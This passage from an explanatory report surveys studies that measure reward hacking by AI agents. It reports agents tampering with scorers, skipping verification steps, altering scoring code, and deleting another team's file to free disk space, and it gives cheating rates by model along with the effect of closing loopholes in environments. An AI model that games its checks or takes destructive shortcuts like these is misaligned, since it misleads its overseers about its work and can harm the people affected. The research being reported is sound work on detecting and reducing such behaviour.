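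Rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Gray Swan counted both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, such as freeing disk space by deleting a file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did such things 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, although their rates on peralice's benchmark differed by a factor of three.

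The number of reward hacks evaluators find also depends on which runs they read. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that METR staff first inspected only the OpenAI o3 runs with suspiciously high scores. When they read every run on the affected tasks, they found many more attempts to hack the reward, because many had failed and so had not produced high scores.

Better graders can reduce cheating without making the tasks harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the code that scores the result. The models took the shortcuts between 0% and 22.3% of the time. Closing the loopholes in the environments lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks as before.
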